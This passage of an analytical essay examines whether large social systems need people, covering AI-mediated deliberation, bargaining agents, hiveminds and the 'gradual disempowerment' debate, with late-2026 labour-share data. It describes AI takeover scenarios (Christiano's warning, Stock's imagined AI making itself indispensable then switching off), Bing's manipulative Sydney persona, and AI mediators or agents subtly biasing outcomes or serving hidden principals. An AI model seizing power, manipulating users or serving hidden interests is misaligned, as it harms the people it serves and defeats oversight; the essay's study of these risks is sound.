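The Amish are a strong counterexample to the pessimists' premise that nobody can stay out for long, but a modern state has helped them a great deal. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the US Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to end their children's schooling after the eighth grade, at about 14. Congress had already exempted self-employed Amish people from Social Security, and the government let Amish men do civilian work instead of fighting. Police and courts protect their farms. In Europe, their ancestors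 faced persecution, and the last Amish congregation merged with a Mennonite one in 1937. The Amish also sell furniture and food to outsiders and use modern hospitals, so they are only partly outside the system.

The Amish example also doesn't prove that people who leave a large system become freer. An Amish church tells its members how to dress and which tools to use. People raised Amish choose as adults whether to be baptized, but the church may shun anyone who is baptized and later leaves. Justice William Douglas, who dissented in part from the *Yoder* decision, wanted the court to hear from the children themselves, because a child whose schooling ends early may have little chance of another life. High retention is therefore weak evidence that the Amish way of life suits those born into it.

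### What mistreating people costs

Henry Ford found that hard assembly-line work could be expensive for the employer too. Workers quit his Michigan plant so often in 1913 that the company had to fill the average job almost four times, an annual turnover of 370%. In January 1914, Ford roughly doubled pay to five dollars a day and cut the working day from nine hours to eight. The economists Daniel Raff and Lawrence Summers reported in 1987 that turnover fell to 54% in 1914 and 16% in 1915.

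But the extra pay came with conditions. Ford's Sociological Department sent investigators to workers' homes to find out whether they drank, saved money and lived respectably. Treating its workers badly had cost the company money, and it responded by improving their lives but also controlling them more. The example therefore supports both optimism and pessimism.

Some broader evidence suggests that companies profit from treating workers well. The economist Alex Edmans found that between 1984 and 2009, shares in companies listed among the best American employers returned about two percentage points a year more than shares in similar firms. Good management might explain both the satisfied staff and the high returns. But in a later comparison of 14 countries, Edmans and two colleagues found higher returns in countries with flexible labour markets, such as the United States and Britain, and not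 in Germany, where hiring and firing are harder. This fits the idea that employers gain most from treating people well when workers can easily change jobs.

The third premise is the most important one in the optimists' argument because most of the others depend on it. A resignation or strike hurts a system only if the system needs the people involved. Large societies offer many roles because they have work for people to do. Even reformers usually achieve more when the people they defend can withhold something valuable. Votes are a partial exception, since a retired person's vote counts as much as a worker's, but they help only while those in power respect the result.

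Being needed does not always protect people. It did not protect enslaved workers on Caribbean plantations, because the planters could replace them, or East Germans, because the government could stop them from leaving.

### AI that helps people agree

The fourth premise, that people notice harm and redesign institutions, is often true, but the redesign is slow. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the rules for allocating donated kidneys in the United States. Patients and others objected that the rules might be unfair to older people and some demographic groups. Many rounds of public consultation led to a new formula that weighs ten variables and won wide praise, but by this account the process took 20 years, far longer than most people on the waiting list could wait.

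AI might speed up such consultations. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker et al., 2024) describes a system called the Habermas Machine, after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher of public discussion. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many possible group statements, for example 32. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and the system combines these predictions as in a ranked-choice election. The members vote on the leading drafts and criticise the winner, and the system uses their criticisms to write a new set.

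The 5,734 participants in the research preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators, and their views often moved closer together. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) puts this modest preference at a little over 56%, where 50% would mean no preference. After the round of criticism, the machine's statements gave minority opinions more weight than their numbers alone would justify.

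The machine's developers think its speed matters more than its skill, since it takes seconds where a human mediator takes minutes. They have tested it only in groups of up to five, but they suggest how it might serve a town. A thousand residents could form 100 virtual tables of ten, and each table would agree on a statement. The machine would then look for agreement within each cluster of ten tables, and finally among the ten clusters. Residents could inspect the statements at each stage.

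One risk is that statements acceptable to everyone say very little. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) compared ten methods of producing a group statement, using AI judges to score the results. The method whose statements best represented the participants scored only about 2 out of 5 for being specific enough to act on. A model told to be specific scored 3 to 4, but one of the two judges found its statements much less representative. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* reports Volpe's philosophical objection that a machine designed to produce consensus may conflict with the purpose of deliberation, which is for people to reason freely together. Participants in the Habermas Machine's procedure never talk to one another.

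AI can also prepare people for discussions they then hold themselves. Revel (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, randomly assigned 1,173 Americans in 391 small groups to different kinds of preparation. Some first talked with a chatbot that helped them examine their own views without steering them towards an answer. Their discussions scored 0.31 standard deviations higher for quality than those of groups without any such preparation, enough to put an average AI-prepared group above about 62% of those groups. Reflecting without AI was less effective. The gain was largest where people disagreed, which is where a social system most needs criticism.

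### Software agents that bargain for people

Seb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind and wrote in a personal capacity, makes a more ambitious proposal in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025). He starts from the economist Ronald Coase's argument that if bargaining were cheap and easy, a polluter and its neighbours could agree on a payment that left both sides better off, without regulation. In practice, it costs too much to find everyone affected, negotiate with them and enforce the result. Krier thinks personal AI agents could remove most of these costs.

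In one of his examples, an agent acting for the parent of a child with asthma sets a price for any diesel lorry to enter their street. The lorry's own agent either pays or chooses another route. If a neighbour in labour needs to reach hospital, everyone's agents drop their prices immediately. In another example, a factory wants to increase its emissions, and the agents of 10,000 residents form a coalition almost instantly and demand a joint price. People who could never have organised a meeting would then have something like a union, which would make both exit and voice much easier.

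Krier recognises that the results depend on which rights and how much money each person starts with. Suppose residents of a poor street accept £2 for each lorry because they need the cash, while residents of a rich street ask for £20. Every lorry will take the poor street, where the children are just as vulnerable to the fumes. He suggests publicly funded agents for people who cannot afford them, and equal votes instead of prices for some community decisions. He also accepts that the state must enforce contracts and prevent catastrophic acts, and that rulers can break their own bargains because nobody above them can enforce the terms.

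Making bargaining easier can also create new problems. One reader of the essay pointed out that some effort is useful because it shows who is serious. AI has made it easy to send an employer a tailored job application, so employers receive more of them and learn less from each. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) likewise expect agents to reduce the cost of searching and making contracts but also to cause congestion and hide prices. They leave open whether people would gain overall.

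### When the mediator belongs to the system

An AI that speaks or bargains for people is itself the product of a large organisation. Google DeepMind developed the Habermas Machine, and a few companies supply the models on which most such tools would run. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, warn that an agent may also serve "shadow principals", such as its developer, a platform or advertisers. Krier expects competition to solve this because users will abandon agents that work against them, but users can do that only if they notice.

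*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), by another Google DeepMind team, reports an experiment in which 879 people, in groups of three, discussed how to divide real money among charities. AI facilitators did not significantly increase agreement, but they moved some charities' shares by up to 5.5 percentage points. People still preferred the discussions with AI, mainly because they felt more included, although participation was no more equal. They also trusted the process more in the same conditions in which the AI influenced the result. The discussions lasted only five minutes and used general-purpose models, so the experiment does not contradict the Habermas Machine's results, but it does mean that participants' approval is poor evidence that an AI mediator is neutral.

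Small biases can also build up as people influence one another. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) asked nine language models to draft or improve posts on contested topics while preserving their meaning. The models tended to push posts in particular directions, for example towards gun control and against atheism. The researchers then modelled a social network in which everyone's opinion is a weighted average of their original view and the AI-edited views of their neighbours.

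A simple case shows how the effect grows. Suppose everyone starts at 50 on a scale from 0 to 100, and the AI moves each post a tenth of the way towards 80. Its first edit turns 50 into 53. If people give 20% of the weight to their original view and 80% to what they read, opinion settles at the value x for which

x = 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × (0.9x + 8), which gives x ≈ 58.6.

A nudge of 3 points has grown into a shift of almost 9. The researchers compare the AI to an "invisible neighbor" who influences everyone and never changes its mind. People are not this simple, and they may resist or stop using the tool. But the researchers also found that when Grok, the AI on the social network X, explained posts, it supported anti-abortion ones more often than pro-choice ones. They traced this to a single guideline from the company. A platform can easily introduce such a bias, and can just as easily correct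 it once somebody finds it.

The risk is greater when people leave the discussion. On Habermolt, the platform that Low and colleagues built, an AI agent interviews its user and can then join debates on its own. In one debate, agents wrote 54 opinions without a fresh interview, and 36 of them began with the same phrase. Users can correct what an agent says for them, but only eight of the 91 who had submitted an opinion through the platform's own agents ever revised one, perhaps because some were satisfied and others never looked. Opinions were more varied when agents interviewed users about the topic, though the researchers had only 33 of these to compare. AI can strengthen people against a system, but this evidence suggests it does so best when it prepares them to speak for themselves.

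### Joining a larger whole

Some optimists go further and welcome becoming part of a larger whole. In *Metaman* (1993), the American biophysicist Gregory Stock compared people to cells in a planetary organism, with libraries as its memory and the mass media as its consciousness. He expected this organism to merge people with machines and to overcome dangers such as famine and floods. The reviewer Patric Hedlund objected that awareness of a danger might not prevent self-destruction, and cited the wars in Yugoslavia, which the world's media were covering as the book appeared.

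Stock returned to the subject in *Generation AI and the Transformation of Human Being* (2026). In an extract that Live Science published as *'We're the best servants anyone could dream of!'*, he argues that a superintelligent AI would have little reason to enslave people, because they already work long hours to build its data centres, chips and power stations. He doesn't believe it will destroy them, but he describes how it could. It would make itself indispensable for a century and then switch itself off, and 95% of people would die within months. The scenario is far-fetched, but it depends on the same closeness between people and machines that Stock welcomes.

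The Belgian cyberneticist Francis Heylighen has developed a more technical version, the "global brain". He argues that the internet is becoming the nervous system of a planetary organism, in which links between ideas grow stronger with use, as connections between brain cells do. Heylighen does not expect this to make people uniform, because a network solves problems better when its members know different things. But this is a reason to preserve only the differences that help solve problems, which might include a chemist's knowledge but not her religion or her jokes.

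### The argument for a hivemind

*In Defence of the Hivemind Society*, by the philosophers Danaher and Petersen, is the most complete defence of joining a larger whole. They distinguish two ways people can merge. In rational unity, people share beliefs, plans and intentions, as a close couple or a good team partly does. In phenomenal unity, they share experiences, for example through devices that connect their brains. Both come in degrees. At the far end, which is the fourth degree of absorption, the members dissolve into the group and no longer have separate moral value.

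1. Moral beliefs have changed so much across history and cultures that we should be open to the possibility that our own are wrong.
2. The belief that individuals matter most is one of these, and it became central to Western morality only gradually.
3. People already belong to groups that are partly unified, so a hivemind would extend something familiar.
4. A hivemind could provide more of several things that people already value.
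5. A way of life can be desirable even if it sacrifices some goods, since every way of life does.
6. Therefore a hivemind is one of the desirable futures open to humanity.

The argument depends mostly on its fourth step. Danaher and Petersen argue that a hivemind would remove the mental barriers that limit intimacy, and could solve problems that are too hard for separate people. Its members would have no separate interests to favour, so they would treat one another impartially. They could also find meaning in belonging to something larger that might outlive any human body.

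A critic can reply that several of these goods need more than one person. Friends can surprise, correct and forgive each other because they have different minds. Danaher and Petersen answer that people who seek intimacy are already trying to overcome their separateness, and that partial hiveminds could preserve some of that separateness. But people can want to know a friend better without wanting the friend to stop being a separate person. Impartiality has a similar weakness, because a mind that looks after all its own parts is looking after itself, which is not altruism.

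Other philosophers doubt that people can give up being separate. Christine Korsgaard argues that the impulses in a human body must settle on one plan of action because the body can do only one thing at a time. Tim Christie adds that humans, unlike the members of a beehive, are physically separate organisms. Danaher and Petersen reply that technology could change both facts, and that a merged group might itself count as a larger individual. Their reply answers the claim that separateness is unavoidable, but not the question of whether losing it would be bad. If List is right that existing group agents are not conscious, a group with rational unity alone would have no experiences of its own to make up for what its members lost.

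Danaher and Petersen insist that nobody should have to join a hivemind. To the objection that agreeing to dissolve into a group is like agreeing to become a slave, they answer that a person who merges completely no longer has a self to suffer from the loss of freedom, as a slave does. They think voluntary euthanasia is a closer comparison. But people usually choose euthanasia to escape known suffering, and someone who joins a hivemind would be giving up a life that may be going well. Competition could also make consent less free. If merged groups could do every job better, a person who stayed separate might be unable to earn a living. Millidge's suggestion that people might join super-minds to avoid being left out raises the same problem.

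It also matters whether people could leave. Suppose an ordinary life has a value of 1, and joining has a 45% chance of doubling it and a 55% chance of reducing it to 0. If people can return to ordinary life as soon as joining goes badly, the expected value is 0.45 × 2 + 0.55 × 1 = 1.45, so joining is worth trying. If they can't, the expected value is 0.45 × 2 = 0.9, and they should stay as they are.

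Danaher and Petersen therefore advise people to try moderate forms first. A trial could mislead them, though, because sharing thoughts with a group may change what they want. If they came to want what the group wants, they would probably vote to stay, whether or not joining had been good for them. They could judge better after some months apart, when they were thinking on their own again and could still refuse to go back.

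## What changes when the system no longer needs people

Even a hivemind would need its members, as armies, mills and delivery apps do. Writers from Butler to Ellul feared that social systems use people too much, but a newer fear is that these systems will stop needing people at all. Strikes would then lose their force, and a government that could raise money and fight wars without its citizens would have less reason to listen to them.

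*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known version of this fear. It argues that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step, as AI takes over the work they did there. This could happen without an AI rebellion or a sudden leap in technology. The argument consists of six claims.

1. Economies, governments and other large systems broadly serve people, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
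2. People keep these systems on their side in two ways. They steer them on purpose, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and they also influence them simply because the systems run on human labour and thought.
3. If AI supplies the labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where these systems already reward things that harm people, AI may pursue the rewards more effectively than people do.
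5. The systems affect one another, so a failure in one can make the others worse.
6. If they all drift away from what people want, people may become unable to command resources or influence events, and eventually even to feed themselves.

### Explicit and implicit alignment

Kulveit and colleagues call a system "aligned" to the extent that it satisfies what people want. An aligned system can still be unjust, and some people in it may not get their way. Alignment can be explicit, through deliberate acts such as votes, strikes, boycotts and donations, or implicit, simply because the system needs people.

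Their example is a cup of coffee. Farmers, lorry drivers and baristas bring it to the customer, mostly for their own reasons, and nobody runs the whole chain for her benefit. The chain serves her because she has money, and she has money mainly because somebody will pay for her work. If nobody would pay for it, the same land and lorries might be used to supply a richer buyer.

Dictatorships depend on people too, because somebody has to staff the police. On the night of 9 November 1989, East German border officers in Berlin faced a growing crowd and opened the gate without orders, which an automated checkpoint might not have done.

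It is hard to say how much protection implicit alignment gives, since nobody has seen a large society without it. Kulveit and colleagues accept that societies which needed people have committed terrible crimes. They claim only that a system that relies on people eventually collapses if it fails to meet their basic needs. Dependence on people therefore limits how bad things can get. This claim is enough for an argument about human extinction, because the worst outcomes become possible once the limit is gone.

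### The economy

According to Kulveit and colleagues, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy and about 60% of output goes to pay for labour, so people account for most of the demand and most of the supply. Earlier machines changed what people did without ending the need for them. A calculator took over the arithmetic, for example, but someone still had to decide what to calculate. AI can increasingly make that decision as well as do the arithmetic.

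Several pressures push firms to replace people with AI. A firm whose managers approve every decision will be slower than a rival that lets software decide. Copying a trained AI takes only computing power, whereas an accountant needs years of training. Employers must also obey minimum-wage and safety laws and pay social security contributions for people, but have few such obligations for AI. Expectations speed up the change. If students and employers think AI will soon do a job well, they stop investing in the skills for it, and firms have fewer capable people to hire.

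Rising wages would not prove that workers were safe. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages grow while AI takes over the first tasks, then collapse before it has taken over all of them. Wages can rise at first partly because the remaining human tasks become bottlenecks, which makes them more valuable.

"Gradual Disempowerment" distinguishes two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today, through investments or government payments, but they direct a shrinking share of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs in a world that looks wealthy, where entertainment could still be almost free. AI-run businesses might outbid them for land and energy, and markets might stop maintaining the supply chains that people depend on.

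Kulveit and colleagues compare people in this position to cattle on an industrial farm, fed and housed by systems they neither understand nor influence. The comparison recalls Butler's, but it understates the danger in one respect, because these systems would not need people the way a farmer needs cattle.

### Culture

Ideas and customs compete to spread, and until now they have needed people to hold them and pass them on. The Shakers, an American sect that forbade its members to have children, grew only while they could win converts or adopt orphans, and have almost disappeared. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this dependence has limited the damage a harmful belief can do, because communities that adopt such beliefs tend to lose out to others. Once AI systems can write, recommend and discuss ideas among themselves, a belief could outlast the people it harms.

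In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes behaved like an emotional and manipulative character called Sydney. Users posted their conversations, journalists wrote about them, and the text became training data for later models. Models from other companies could then slip into similar behaviour after a few lines of prompting. The harm was slight, but this early example suggests that a pattern can spread because machines reproduce it easily.

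As an example of relative disempowerment in culture, they cite Indigenous peoples in North America. Many of their artists have better tools and larger audiences than ever, yet their cultures remain marginal in the countries around them. Human art could likewise flourish while AI produced most of what people read and watched. People might not object, as many users in Sharma and colleagues' study approved of conversations that risked distorting their beliefs.

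### The state

Governments need citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues think AI could make governments less dependent on citizens in all three roles. It could generate most of the taxable income, watch and police the population, and draft or interpret laws too complex for people to understand. Elections might continue while politicians relied on AI to work out what to propose and what the existing law meant.

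Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, use a formula from the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most that a government can raise by taxing labour, as a share of national output:

maximum revenue = (1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α)).

Here α is the share of income that goes to capital, and ε measures how strongly taxable work responds to taxes. If ε is 1 and capital's share rises from 40% to 90%, the maximum falls from 37.5% of output to about 9%. A government that wanted to spend as much as before would have to get most of its money elsewhere.

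Kulveit and colleagues compare this future to "rentier states", which live on oil or other natural wealth rather than on taxes from their citizens. Irwin and colleagues make the same comparison but wrongly claim that most citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Both governments provide for their citizens fairly well but give them little say, which is closer to relative than to absolute disempowerment. Norway, an encouraging exception, was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one. This suggests that people can keep their power if strong institutions exist before the money arrives, though Norway has always depended on its citizens' work.

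### How one failure can cause another

These systems might correct one another, as when a government regulates a harmful industry, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence can run in any direction. Tobacco companies used their profits for decades to shape public policy and public attitudes. Companies that gain from replacing workers could similarly spend part of the gain on lobbying and advertising for more replacement.

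A remedy can also move the problem elsewhere. Suppose AI takes most jobs and the government pays everyone an income from taxes on AI. This solves poverty, but it gives the government more power over its citizens, because they now depend on its payments and it no longer depends on their earnings. Censoring harmful AI content would carry a similar risk, since it would give officials more control over what voters believe.

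The fifth claim is therefore plausible, but it doesn't establish that failures will usually spread faster than corrections. Votes and public anger also affect the economy, as the supporters of Britain's Factory Acts showed. Kulveit and colleagues give reasons to expect the harmful influences to grow stronger as AI improves, but they don't estimate how strong those influences or the corrections would be.

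### An illustrative example of who gets the income

Suppose the lower 90% of households earn 75% of all wages and own 30% of all capital, meaning shares, property and other assets that bring in income. These are invented round numbers. If labour receives 60% of national income and capital receives 40%, the share of all income that goes to these households is

0.75 × 60% + 0.30 × 40% = 57%.

If AI reduces labour's part to 10%, their share becomes

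0.75 × 10% + 0.30 × 90% = 34.5%.

The result is very different if they own 60% of capital.

| Capital owned by the lower 90% | Their share of income when labour gets 60% | Their share when labour gets 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 57% | 34.5% |
| 60% | 69% | 61.5% |

The first row supports the pessimist's view. These households lose two-fifths of their share even though nobody has confiscated anything. Families with no capital would do much worse than the average, because the economy would have to become six times as large for them to keep their present income.

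The second row supports the optimistic case because wide ownership protects most of the households' share even when wages almost vanish. Growth could also help. If the economy grew by about 65%, the households in the first row would have as much income as before, but a smaller share of the total. They would be disempowered only in the relative sense, unless land and energy prices rose so far that the same income bought much less.

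A tax could also close the gap. In the first row, the richest tenth receive capital income equal to 63% of the national total. Taxing that income at about 36% and giving the revenue to everyone else would restore the lower 90% to their original 57%. But they would then get about two-fifths of their income from the government, the dependence that worries Kulveit and colleagues. If they owned capital themselves, they would depend less on each year's government budget.

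Irwin and colleagues propose raising the money through a percentage tax on what companies charge for tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process. Each country would tax the AI used there, so countries without large AI companies would also receive revenue. Irwin and colleagues want governments to pass such taxes early, while governments still have reasons to care about their citizens' incomes. The proposal faces practical difficulties, since the same sentence can produce different numbers of tokens in different languages, and people can run some models on their own machines.

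In this example, all the income still goes to human beings, and the richest tenth increase their share from 43% to 65.5%. Most people therefore lose power, but humanity as a whole does not. The main dispute is over whether humanity as a whole could lose power too.

### Whether everyone would lose power, or only most people

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson, who studies the risk that AI could help a small group seize power, accepts that wages may disappear. But he argues that people would still receive the income from an automated economy, because they own the capital and could have AI invest it for them. He sees no competitive reason for them to let AI own property, since an owner can compete just as well by telling an AI to make them as much money as possible. If AI systems did earn wages, a government could tax those wages, or competition among easily copied AIs might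 leave the AIs with nothing to save.

He makes a similar argument about culture. AI may produce most of it, but people with money would still choose what to consume. People harmed by addictive content would visibly do badly, and others would copy those who were flourishing. As for the state, he finds it hard to see how the leaders of a few countries and companies could lose control if their AI was honest and served them. The AI would warn them, and there would be few enough of them to make a deal.

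Davidson concludes that the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment depend on one of two more familiar dangers: misaligned AI, which fails to pursue what its users want, or a small group of people gaining most of the power. He also argues that work on a slow danger can wait, because people will understand it better once it begins and will have powerful AI to help them. Handing decisions to AI need not be a loss, since an aligned AI might govern better than selfish and short-sighted people do.

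Jan Kulveit replied that property is less secure than this suggests. During a rapid upheaval it is hard to know which assets to own, and any claim to them depends on a state that will enforce it. His co-author David Duvenaud noted that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way at the time to buy shares in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. He added that workers who lose their savings can still earn wages, but someone who lives only on investments may have nothing left after a single theft or bad law.

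These are good reasons to think many people would lose out, but they don't show that AI would gain at the expense of all humans. As one reader pointed out, a law that keeps ordinary investors out would probably keep AI systems out too. The likely winners would be the people already allowed to invest.

Kulveit further argues that people can hold formal power without real control. Britain collects taxes in the King's name, through His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, yet the King has almost no say in how much the government collects or how it spends the money. In the same way, an automated company might earn money for human owners who no longer control it. The older fear of absorption can also extend to presidents and chief executives. Kulveit thinks the AI inside a government or company would serve the institution rather than the person at its head, since such people are often closer to servants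 of the organisation than to its masters.

The royal example is weaker than it seems because, as another reader objected, English kings lost much of their power by force rather than gradually. Parliament's army defeated Charles I, who was beheaded, and James II lost his throne in 1688. Later kings gave up their remaining power partly because they knew what might happen if they refused. If AI gained power the same way, it would look more like a takeover. But persuasion also played a part, since many aristocrats read Voltaire and other critics of their privileges. AI that wrote most of the world's books and films might likewise persuade people to hand over power, regardless of who held the wealth.

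David Krueger, another co-author, suggested that leaders could give up control even if they were well informed. Each might accept a bargain in which they are rich and powerful for a hundred years and then their AI does as it pleases. Anyone who refused would fall behind in the meantime. Even leaders who wanted to stop might fail to agree on how to divide the benefits of stopping. Davidson replied that this scenario still involves misaligned AI, because leaders with aligned AI could hand over control to a system that kept serving them. Krueger disagreed. He thinks people may deliberately build AI that seeks power, or may know how to make AI safe but decide that doing so would require giving up too much.

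Part of this disagreement is about what "aligned" means. Kulveit calls an AI aligned if it does roughly what its developer wants and settles conflicts without terrible results. That definition includes a system that makes money for a company while the company slowly weakens democracy. The same system would be misaligned if alignment required serving humanity's considered interests. Davidson is right that a stricter standard would remove much of the danger, but developers would still have to meet it, and competition may reward them for falling short of it.

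Davidson also tried to build the strongest version of the argument. He imagined about 20 leading AI companies and several rival blocs of countries. Their AI does not seek power, but it wastes resources on things that people don't value. Those who use it most get ahead of their neighbours, and they adopt beliefs that excuse the waste. Fewer people come to want an AI that tells them the truth about this. He found the story more convincing than he had expected but still doubted that culture would change so much, partly because longer lives would keep the older generation around. One of the paper's co-authors replied that old people usually lose influence well before they die.

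For a household in the lower 90%, it may matter little whether its power has passed to machines or to a few thousand owners. The difference matters more for remedies, because voting rights, taxes and wide ownership can restrain a human elite but would do much less if the elite had also lost control to machines.

### Resistance and conflict

The philosopher Petr Jedlička argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that gradual scenarios include feedback that makes matters worse but omit feedback that could slow or reverse the decline. He considers it unlikely that people would watch their society slide towards disaster with little resistance, as they do in these accounts.

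Jedlička's historical examples are the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the farm labourers who destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the early 1830s. He sees an early form of similar resistance in hunger strikes against AI companies, attempts to sabotage models by corrupting their training data, and union contracts that limit the use of AI. The workers at risk now are often highly skilled, so they may be better at organising. He imagines a future conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose jobs or investments depend on AI, and an opposition of people displaced by it.

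He also expects countries to take different paths. The European Union protects workers more strongly than the United States does, and the Chinese government controls companies and public debate more tightly. He therefore thinks a series of local struggles with different results is more likely than a single worldwide process of disempowerment.

Jedlička uses "social singularity" to mean a social upheaval caused by people's expectations of advanced AI, perhaps before that AI exists. Similarly, in a bank run, even a sound bank can fail because enough customers expect it to and withdraw their money. But a prediction that AI will disempower people might instead frighten them into preventing it.

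He is right that Kulveit and colleagues say little about how resistance might unfold, but they don't assume people will do nothing. They believe intervention is still possible, and they propose limits on AI's authority, taxes, faster democratic procedures and ways to measure human influence. They also say revolt may fail because a state with advanced surveillance and automated weapons could stop protests before they became dangerous.

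The examples of successful resistance also depended on a need for people, and AI may remove that need. Hollywood's writers won limits on studios' use of AI in 2023 after a 148-day strike, which hurt the studios because they needed scripts. The Luddites had less leverage because less skilled workers could run many of the new machines. The government sent thousands of soldiers against them and made machine-breaking a capital offence. Resistance is therefore most promising early, while employers and governments still need large numbers of people.

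Another reply is that people may not notice what they are losing. Sahoo (2026), in *Memetic Capture*, argues that people can see when they have lost a job or when their votes no longer count, but a change in culture also changes what they want. They might never feel the loss that would lead them to resist. This is adaptive preference on the scale of a society, and it is open to the same abuse as Marcuse's theory of false needs. But Sahoo also proposes an index, which others could check, of how much of a society's culture people still make, choose and discuss with one another. A fall in the index would not prove that people were worse off, but it could prompt them to consider the question before their standards had changed.

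Jedlička concedes that authorities may crush a revolt and come out stronger. He also warns that although past societies escaped technological traps, future ones may not. His critique gives good grounds to expect a more violent and uneven future than the one Kulveit and colleagues describe, but much weaker grounds to expect a safe one, since governments at war or afraid of their own citizens would have even more reason to automate their armies and police.

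### Where things stood in late 2026

Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that American workers' pay and benefits fell to a record low as a share of gross domestic income, according to Commerce Department figures. That put 2026 on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half.

A different official measure of labour's share was also at its lowest, 52.8%, in the second quarter of 2026 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*). It covers businesses outside farming and includes an estimate for the work of the self-employed, which helps to explain why it is higher than the other measure. It was 53.7% one quarter earlier and 63.9% at the start of 2000, according to *A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026). The decline is hard to reconcile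 with Kulveit and colleagues' statement that labour's share of the American economy has stayed near 60% for over a century, although they used different data.

The figures do not show that AI caused the fall. Much of it came in the 2000s, long before companies could buy useful chatbots, and economists have blamed foreign competition, weaker unions and the growth of very large firms. Output per hour rose by 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. That is a respectable rate, but it should have been much higher if machines were already replacing people throughout the economy. Crosby also notes that unemployment was fairly low while corporate profits rose by 9% in a single quarter. So far this looks more like Engels' pause, when workers were still needed but received little of the gain, than like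 an economy that can do without them.

Past trends are little help in predicting how soon that could change. If labour's share kept falling at its average rate since 2000, it would take about a century to drop from 52.8% to the 10% in the example. At the rate it fell in the second quarter of 2026, it would take about 12 years. Neither calculation is a forecast, and a single quarter is a particularly poor guide.

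American businesses are taking up AI quickly, though most still do not use it. The US Census Bureau's survey found that the share of firms using AI to produce goods or services rose from 3.7% in autumn 2023 to nearly 10% in August 2025, and the share has kept rising since. But such surveys count a shop that uses a chatbot to write advertisements the same as a company that has automated a whole department, so they are a poor measure of how much firms still need people. Research by Erik Brynjolfsson and his colleagues, cited by Irwin and colleagues, is more telling. It found in 2025 that job prospects had worsened for young people in the occupations most exposed to AI, but not for experienced workers in the same occupations. If employers stop training beginners, they will eventually run short of experienced people, which would give them another reason to automate.

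Public opinion offers some support for Jedlička. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, half of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, up from 37% in 2021, and 10% were more excited than concerned. Worry has remained widespread in 2026. But people can worry about a technology and still use it every day, and Jedlička says the protests he describes were not yet large enough to halt AI's spread.

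### Sudden takeover and accumulating harm

Some researchers think a slow loss of influence is the less urgent problem. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026. In November he opened his Hinton Lectures in Toronto by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years" (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). Christiano uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursue their own goals and make the important decisions on Earth, as people do now, and that anyone who tried to stop them would be as powerless as one person against the US military. He said that events of the previous three to six months looked like what one might expect shortly before a disaster (Gibbs, 2026, *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*).

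A takeover needs AI that seeks power and can defeat those who resist. Gradual disempowerment needs neither, because each AI could do what its employer asked while the combined result left people without influence. The two could still happen together, because an army or a power grid that AI already runs would be easier for AI to seize. Christiano also described a slower route in 2019, in which AI helps people achieve whatever they can measure at the expense of what they care about. If he is right about the next three years, the slow process may not have time to finish, and Davidson's advice to deal with it as it appears would make sense only if people survive the faster danger.

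*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes another slow route. It contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, such as a takeover, with an "accumulative" one, in which many smaller harms weaken society until some event causes an irreversible collapse. For example, fake videos might destroy trust in elections, automated fraud might destroy trust in banks, and job losses might leave millions of people angry and poor. A cyberattack on the payment system could then bring down the government and the food supply, though a healthier country would have survived it. This route ends with institutions that have stopped working, whereas in the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe, institutions may work extremely well for purposes that have nothing to do with people.

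| | Takeover | Accumulating harm | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| How people lose | AI overpowers them | A shock brings down a weakened society | Institutions stop needing them |
| Must AI seek power? | Yes | No | No |
| The economy just before the end | Possibly normal | Fragile | Possibly booming |

Fast growth, efficient public services and low crime would suggest that the collapse Kasirzadeh describes was not close. They would not show whether people could still change how the economy or the government worked. If AI had produced these results by replacing workers and officials, people might have less power to do so than before.

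## Whether the danger is one to the species

People who lose power can sometimes win it back, so even a severe loss of influence need not threaten the species. Absorption would be an existential risk, as Bostrom and Ord define the term, only if it ended humanity or permanently ruined its prospects. That could happen if humans died out, if the population shrank too far to recover, or if people survived but permanently lost their influence.

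### Extinction

A system that absorbs people depends on them, so absorption is unlikely to kill everyone unless people are later replaced and can no longer get the resources to feed themselves. The decline that Kulveit and colleagues describe ends at this stage.

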